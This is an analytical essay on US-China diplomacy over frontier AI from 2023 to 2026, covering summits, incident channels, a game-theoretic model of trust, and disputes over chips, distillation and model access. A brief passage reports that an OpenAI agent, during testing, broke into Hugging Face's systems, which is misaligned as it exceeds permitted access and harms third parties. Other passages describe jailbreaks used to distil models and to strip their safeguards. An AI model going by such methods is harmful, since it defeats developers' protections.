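# Why diplomacy on frontier AI has been hard to sustain, and the case for starting with technical working groups

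## Official talks on AI since 2023 and what they agreed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, and the two countries own most of the hardware the models depend on. A United Nations scientific panel estimates that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

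A frontier AI model might help someone build a biological weapon, act outside its operators' control, or give a commander false information in a crisis. Washington and Beijing both say they share some of these dangers. They promised in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, met once in May 2024, then let the talks lapse until September 2026. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but had made public very little about how either would work.

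### Tracks of diplomacy and kinds of promise

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials. Track 2 talks are between outside experts only, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series in which Chinese and Western scientists have drafted joint statements since 2023. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes one such meeting, which the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted in August 2026 for about 40 people, including Chinese officials, academics and American business figures. The topics included AI, trade, healthcare and food security. Participants in Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks can raise ideas that no government is ready to endorse, but only Track 1 talks can commit a government.

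Officials' promises also differ considerably in strength. A declaration states an aim or a principle. A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as giving notice of a military exercise or an accident, that reduces fear and misreading without limiting anyone's capability. A verified limit caps or bans something and includes verification, a way for one party to check that another is complying.

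Verified limits, confidence-building measures and declarations differ partly in how clearly they set out who must do what, by when, and how the other side would know. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, a verified limit, specified all three. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases to count. A year later, the two governments agreed on a confidence-building measure that required each to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to name the launch and impact areas. This agreement didn't remove any missiles, but it set a clear duty and deadline, and early-warning satellites would detect an unannounced launch. Declarations tend to define duties loosely, without a deadline or a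 way to check compliance.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Neither government's account of the meeting included the joint pledge on AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear command that press reports had predicted before the summit.

At Woodside, both governments promised to talk about AI but set no date. Verification is hardly an issue, because each side can see whether the other has turned up. That makes a promise to meet about the easiest promise for two governments that distrust each other to make, though a single meeting fulfils it. Most of what they have promised each other on AI since then has been of this kind.

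The single meeting took place behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with diplomats and security officials leading the delegations. It produced no joint statement. Afterwards, the United States called the discussion candid and constructive and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China, in its own account, objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. In August 2024, after the American national security adviser Jake Sullivan visited Beijing, the Chinese side spoke of holding a second round at a suitable time, but none followed.

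At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their public accounts of the meeting, which makes it the firmest thing the two countries have said together about AI. It was a new commitment for China. In May 2024 an American official had urged Beijing and Moscow to make it, pointing out that the United States, Britain and France already had.

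The Lima commitment fairly clearly requires each leader to leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people. It applies at once and has no end date. But nobody has said how either side would know whether the other was complying. Neither government would open its nuclear command system to a rival, and the statement includes no other means of verification. The commitment is also narrow. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software that might sort radar warnings, estimate an enemy's intentions or rank options for a leader with minutes to choose. A president could comply with its wording while acting on a picture of events that a machine had assembled. The declaration still has some value, because a government that later automated its launch decisions would be breaking its public word.

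### The gap of 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and on his first day revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety. That July his administration published an AI plan that described a race for dominance and called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

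Trump and Xi met once that year, on 30 October in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce on tariffs and rare earths. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the fields where the two countries might cooperate. Neither side set a date for more talks or announced that the Geneva dialogue had ended. The dialogue had no calendar, no secretariat and no unfinished task that obliged anyone to call the next meeting, so a change of administration was enough to stop it. The next official session took place 28 months after Geneva.

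### Beijing and New York, 2026

Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The report doesn't give a date, an agenda or the level of the officials who would take part. The two countries had made essentially the same promise at Woodside thirty months earlier.

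Observers disagreed about how much the summit mattered. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) judged that it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, looked at the wider bargain and saw Beijing trying to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls (government limits on selling goods such as advanced chips abroad). The two readings are compatible, because a government can want talks on AI for their own sake and also value them as part of a calmer relationship in which Washington holds back on tariffs and export controls.

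The promised talks came four months later, as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and told reporters afterwards that the talks had focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) adds that Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

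The Chinese commerce ministry described the session a little differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes its spokesman as saying that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during that mechanism's eighth round. The Geneva dialogue came earlier, so the session was a first only within the trade talks. The trade mechanism had met eight times, compared with once for the Geneva dialogue, and ministers on both sides care about keeping it going. But AI talks held within it are also exposed to trade disputes. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could end the AI talks along with the trade talks.

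### The Washington agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump wrote on social media that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic and added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). He had begun using the term in place of "artificial intelligence" at the UN earlier that week. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. Trump's Treasury Secretary had nonetheless proposed the alert system five days before.

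The American and Chinese governments each published an account of what they agreed. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one came from the State Council, China's cabinet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages of both. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds what the White House said about terminology, and Qiushi's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) contains the Chinese foreign ministry's reply on that point, given in answer to a reporter.

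| Point | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its standing in September | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Line for incidents | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
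| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Beijing "respects" the American wording |

The accounts match closely on substance. Both refer to the "next" exchange of a dialogue that the leaders had only just created, which suggests that both governments count the New York session as the first round.

The disagreement over the name is mostly about courtesy. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, "superintelligence" (SI). When a reporter asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American wording, but it kept calling the technology artificial intelligence. It neither confirmed that Xi had agreed to anything nor contradicted Trump. Still, the two names could lead the governments to classify the same incident differently. In most technical writing, "superintelligence"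 means a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field, a much smaller class than AI. If a bank's trading model failed across borders, or a coding agent broke into a foreign company's network, a Chinese official could call it an AI incident while an American official argued that it fell below the level of SI. Trump seems to intend only a change of name, which would avoid this problem, but neither government has published a definition that would settle the question.

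On the three questions, the dialogue did slightly better than its predecessors. It required both governments to exchange views and, for the first time, set a month by which they had to do so. The incident channel could matter more, because it would be the first confidence-building measure between the two countries aimed at AI accidents. In September the governments agreed to establish the channel but set no date. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Until the governments settle these points, neither can accuse the other of failing to report an incident.

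Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to China's state broadcaster, gave one reason the September text was thin. It wrote in early October that people close to the Chinese negotiating team had told it time was very short in September, and that the two sides planned to take up concrete questions in November. The commentary, carried in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk, how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what follows if a government fails to report. The commentary has no official standing, but its list is close to the three questions, which suggests that people near the Chinese side saw the same gaps in the September text as outsiders did.

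At the summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on a related subject, military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts told it that the summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

On 10 November, American officials gave two rather different previews of the next leaders' meeting. Bessent told a gala in New York that the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters after a G7 meeting that there had been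 conversations "at a technical level" and that each side had heard the other's perspective, but that there was nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent's agenda was an American one. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing before release nor human authority over decisions.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American chip restrictions. The Chinese readout, which Xiong (2026) reproduces from Xinhua in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, includes one sentence from Xi on AI, saying that the two countries should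 strengthen communication and coordination to guard against its security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Elsewhere in the readout, Trump calls for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his term where Xi refers to AI. The readout also says that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it sets no date for the plan and does not say whether it will cover AI.

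The next day, back in Washington, Bessent gave a much stronger account, telling the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If both governments stood behind this rule, it would go well beyond the Lima commitment, covering military force in general rather than only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's readout contains no agreement on military decisions, whereas both governments published the nuclear commitment in 2024. Bessent also described the rule inconsistently in the interview, applying it to "any" military decision at one point and to "major military actions" or a "major military operation" at others. The narrower wording would leave out most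 of what armed forces do with AI, such as picking targets for a single strike or steering a drone through jamming. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring human control, the term used at Lima, because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds would count as involved.

The leaders may have agreed on this and the Chinese side may have chosen to leave it out. Or Xi may have said roughly what the readout reports, that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent took it as a military commitment. We cannot tell which from the public record. For now, the evidence for an understanding is an American report that the published Chinese account of the meeting does not support. Even if Bessent is right, nobody has said what either military must change or how the other would find out whether it had.

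### The November round and the meeting in Miami

No report has surfaced in English- or Chinese-language news that the dialogue round both governments had promised for November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes wrote that the governments had announced no date. A week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the round as due in November. It appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, so the article, at least, did not treat that meeting as the promised round.

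This is weak evidence that the round did not happen. Rubio's remark about technical conversations shows that the two sides do talk without announcing it, and officials may have met quietly, or by video, in the last week of the month. Washington might also count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the round, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Outsiders depend on the two governments to say whether they met. This was the only AI promise with a deadline, and the deadline passed without either government visibly claiming to have kept the promise.

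Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time that year in mid-December, at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the American hosts had cut back the G20's own agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Trade is their first priority. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expects them to make the final decision there on tariff cuts for some $30 billion of imports from each side and on the future of the tariff truce. Rubio said in November that AI would also feature at the G20, but neither Bessent's account of Shenzhen nor the Chinese readout mentions an AI agreement being prepared for Miami.

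### Declarations among many states

In late September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he answered that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but supported the UN as the main channel. The wider forums have included many more governments than the bilateral talks, but they have done no better on the three questions.

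The first was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, two weeks before Woodside. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to identify risks together, support research and meet again. The declaration set no dates except for further summits, and no signatory could have proved that another had broken it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, reached a more concrete agreement with leading companies on testing models before and after release.

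The Paris summit of February 2025 had a broader theme and ended with less agreement. About sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation in his speech there, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The Paris statement committed its signatories to even less on safety than the Bletchley declaration, which the United States and China had both signed fifteen months earlier.

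The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had the widest membership of these talks. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, scientists and civil society. It produced discussion, and participants had a first report from an independent scientific panel, whose chairs chose not to recommend policies so as not to politicise the evidence. The American speaker, a senior adviser from the White House science office, talked about adoption, growth and liberty. In the consultations beforehand, most non-government groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, so limits on frontier models are not the most pressing matter for many member states.

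China and the United States have also each sought other countries' support for their own initiatives. Tanner and colleagues record that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and that 34 joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI at a June summit on supply chains for chips and minerals. The UN dialogue is the only standing forum that includes both powers and all other countries. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session covered by its present mandate.

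## How mutual suspicion blocks agreement

Two governments can fear the same danger, prefer an agreement to a race, and still race because neither is sure what the other will do. Political scientists have studied this problem since the early Cold War, mostly as it applies to weapons. Their models help explain how much trust an agreement needs. They also explain why disputes over chips, copied AI models and access to American systems can damage talks on AI safety even when negotiators keep those subjects off the agenda.

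### The security dilemma and trust

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave the standard analysis in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits may lose. It is also worse when a state cannot tell whether its neighbour's preparations are defensive or offensive. This is harder to tell with tanks, which can hold a border or cross it, than with a fixed fortress.

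By Jervis's test, defensive and offensive uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a power company's software so that engineers can repair them will find the same flaws for someone who wants to cut the power. It is less clear whether attackers have the advantage, because defenders can use the same models, though repairing a flaw usually takes longer than finding it. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, who helps run a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that AI systems are so complex, opaque and fast-changing that governments struggle to verify one another's intentions, and so fear miscalculation as well as accidents.

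Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. This belief about motives can be stronger or weaker, and it has little to do with personal warmth. Ng reported that Trump and Xi held hands and hugged briefly in Shenzhen, but a leader who meant to break an agreement could be just as friendly.

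### How much trust an agreement needs

Suppose two governments must each choose to race or to restrain their most advanced AI, for instance by holding back new models until they pass agreed safety tests. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each outcome is worth to one government, and the other government faces the same table.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
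| This government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This government races | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best. The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other pulls ahead.

Let p be the chance that the other side shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1−p). Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ 3p + 2(1−p), or p ≥ 2/3. A government that puts p at 60% expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would have preferred that neither side did.

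Each government must also guess what the other thinks of it. Suppose Beijing is willing to restrain its AI development but believes that Washington sees only a 60% chance that Beijing is willing. Beijing should then expect Washington to race, and should race as well. So two governments can fail to reach an agreement that both would have kept.

The threshold depends on how much a government loses if it restrains itself and the other side does not. If restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice once p, the probability that the other side also restrains itself, reaches 1/2. If restraining alone is worth −2, p must reach 4/5. A government loses little if the other side cheats on a promise to compare safety tests, so that promise needs much less trust than a promise to stop training larger models.

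A government might value racing alone at 5 instead of 3 if it thought that the first country to build much stronger AI would gain a lasting military advantage. Racing would then be worth 5p + 2(1−p), or 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. Even a government certain of the other's restraint would get 5 by racing and 4 by restraining, so no level of trust would be enough to make it restrain itself. Restraint is the better choice only if the government expects that the other side would probably catch it cheating and make it lose more than it gained.

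These numbers fit Kydd's distinction between a trustworthy government, which values racing alone at 3, and an untrustworthy one, which values it at 5. Each government knows its own number but has to infer the other's from what the other does and says. In July 2026 Trump said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", as Asia Times reported. A Chinese analyst could easily take that as a sign that the American number is 5.

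Real governments choose many times and can show more or less restraint, and companies make most of the decisions. The example still helps in understanding the disputes of 2026, because each one gave at least one government a reason to lower its estimate of p.

### Chips and remote computing

The longest-running dispute is over compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The United States kept the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China from 2019 and banned the export of high-end Nvidia chips to China from October 2022. It has tightened the rules since, but not steadily. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a worldwide licensing scheme that Biden's officials had issued that January. In January 2026 it allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China on conditions, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated in April that none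 had yet shipped, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026).

Under these rules, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent the use of one in a data centre in Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

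On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule to close the gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need one if the data centre provides such compute to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

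The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. The rule counts the combined compute of linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

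American officials present all this as enforcement of existing limits. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from getting around restrictions on sensitive technology by renting computers in third countries. Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual phrase for American law applied abroad, and it has some basis here because an American agency is deciding what a Malaysian data centre may rent to a Chinese customer, and the rule still applies to American chips after a foreign company has built them into its own equipment.

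China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to settle the matter through consultation.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Who wrote it may trouble Beijing as much as the timing. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China. Chinese officials could conclude that the safety dialogue and the chip controls are parts of one plan, or that Bessent keeps the two separate, as he did in New York in September when the sides left chip controls out of the discussion.

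The Megaspeed affair also suggests that Washington had sometimes held back. Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. According to ABC News, when Trump was asked about this, he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024. If Trump was right, an American official had accepted some risk for the sake of the relationship. But nobody had told Beijing, so the delay could not raise its estimate of p, and at home the delay led to a charge of negligence.

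### Distillation and the charge against Moonshot

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce its abilities cheaply. Developers often distill their own models, but the dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, The Next Web reported.

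The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo to government agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He said they used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He wrote that the administration would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

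Kratsios also made a safety argument. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he wrote that distillation lets a company "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". A developer who trains a model on a cautious model's answers can leave out the refusals. If this happens often, the abilities of American models will spread without the safeguards that American companies built for them, and both governments have reason to worry about that.

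The Chinese response treated the memo as a move in the technology contest. According to Reuters, the Chinese embassy in Washington opposed "the baseless allegations" and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. A commentary from Fudan University called the memo part of a new round of technology controls and traced it to American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. The Associated Press similarly noted in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) that the memo singled out China as the country was narrowing the gap with the United States.

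In July Kratsios accused a single company, Moonshot AI, which had just released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that performed well in coding and reasoning. He said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, but presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said the company had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Nvidia's head disagreed about the chips (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

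Several AI researchers called the distillation charge political or reckless. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports their argument that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs, so using them is not theft of intellectual property. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days.

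The dates behind the joke make large-scale copying harder to believe but do not rule it out. On 1 July Anthropic restored two models that the Commerce Department had made it withdraw on 12 June. If Fable 5 was one of them, as seems likely, customers could use it before the withdrawal, and Moonshot would have had a longer window to copy it. A developer can also add distilled data late in training, without starting again.

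On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the accusation a formal finding. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and said that distillation was the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it. It described a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that hide where a request comes from, and repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable 5 data to train K3. China rejected the accusation as "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

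At least one detail in the advisory is open to challenge. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but they include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the dates wrong. The mistake, if it is one, does not clear DeepSeek, but a government that already thinks the charge is a pretext will notice it.

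The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. This matters more for an agreement than who owns a model's outputs. An American official who accepts the agencies' claim may reason that a government that lets its companies get around terms of service would also let them get around a safety limit. However, knowing about the campaigns is a weaker charge than directing them, and officials in any country know about business practices they have neither ordered nor stopped.

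### Access to American models

American companies and officials also decide who may use the strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release because it was good at finding security flaws. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

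The security dilemma is unusually clear here. For the American side, giving Mythos to a Chinese bank or state company would mean supplying a tool for breaking into networks, with no way to limit its use to repairs. Meanwhile, a group of mostly American organisations had a head start in finding flaws in software that Chinese hospitals and banks also run. Chinese officials could not know whether everyone with access would report those flaws or some would keep them to exploit. Both worries are reasonable, and both would remain even if each government had only defensive aims.

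The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis published by Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, described the wider arrangement as a licensing system in practice. Washington saw the order as applying to models the caution it already applied to chips, but it gave Beijing reason to expect that the United States could cut off access to a model at short notice, and so gave Chinese companies a reason to rely on their own models.

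The order also kept a leading American company's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. A government that cared only about winning the race would have seen that as a setback. But Washington acted alone and asked nothing of China in return, so Beijing learned little about whether the United States would keep a mutual promise.

China and the United States distrust each other's technology. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on security grounds, and considered extra reviews of Chinese AI models. Xiao worries that a cycle of such measures could undermine the dialogue both governments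 had agreed to restart.

### Coalitions and open-weight models

In mid-November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains. It came out of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the security of those supply chains. *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, lists the partners as Australia, Britain, Israel, India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. The declaration covers software, materials, know-how, ports, communications and energy supply. The State Department described plans for joint working groups on AI applications, supply chains and security.

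The signatories see protecting these supply chains as a shared task amid competition with China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the leaders' meeting, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles. She added that the two sides were still in touch about the meeting. Her answer was much milder than the one the chip rule drew a day later, perhaps because the declaration did not immediately take anything away from China.

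China has its own coalition. According to Xiao's September article, some people in American policy circles saw the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica. The American coalition is also less solid than the Chinese complaint implies. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration at almost the same time that BIS listed it as a country with a high risk of diverting chips to China.

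Chinese companies have won influence abroad partly by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese media present these models with pride. Asia Times quotes a Global Times commentary arguing that they had grown strong enough to alarm the leading American laboratories, and that China would earn a say in AI's "norms, rules and standards of access". Supporters can also point to an incident in July when, during testing, an OpenAI agent got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain it.

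American officials have reason to see open-weight releases as both a strategic move and a safety risk. A company can withdraw a model it offers only through its own service, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can train away its safeguards. Each release of a more capable open model therefore permanently reduces what the two governments could restrict by agreement. Open weights let outsiders test a model thoroughly, which could help an agreement, but tests of a finished model reveal little about what its developer is training next.

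### Containment and acquisition

Many Chinese analysts suspect that American talk of AI safety is meant to hold China back. Xiao wrote in a March essay that people in China widely believe the United States uses security language to hide an intent to contain China's development, and that they see the American-led framework for AI as an exclusive system of rules and alliances. Before the September summit, Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on what China truly wanted, access to technology and looser export controls, according to Asia Times. Chen thought Washington was using the talks to write global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind.

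American statements give this view some support. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up. Lim and Kok report that he also warned in the essay that Chinese leadership in the field "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". These positions are consistent, and Amodei may well believe both, but a Chinese reader sees a request to slow down from someone who also wants China to stay second.

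The worked example leaves out this problem because it gives both governments the same payoffs. A limit on capability would suit the leader better than the follower, since it would tend to freeze the gap between them. Suppose mutual restraint is worth only 2.5 to Beijing instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same. Restraint is then worth 2.5p to Beijing and racing is worth p + 2, which is always higher, so Beijing would refuse even if it trusted Washington completely. Some Chinese objections to American proposals are therefore about the terms and would remain however much trust improved. To win Beijing's agreement, a limit would have to leave China better placed or cover dangers where being behind makes no difference, such as AI helping terrorists build a biological weapon.

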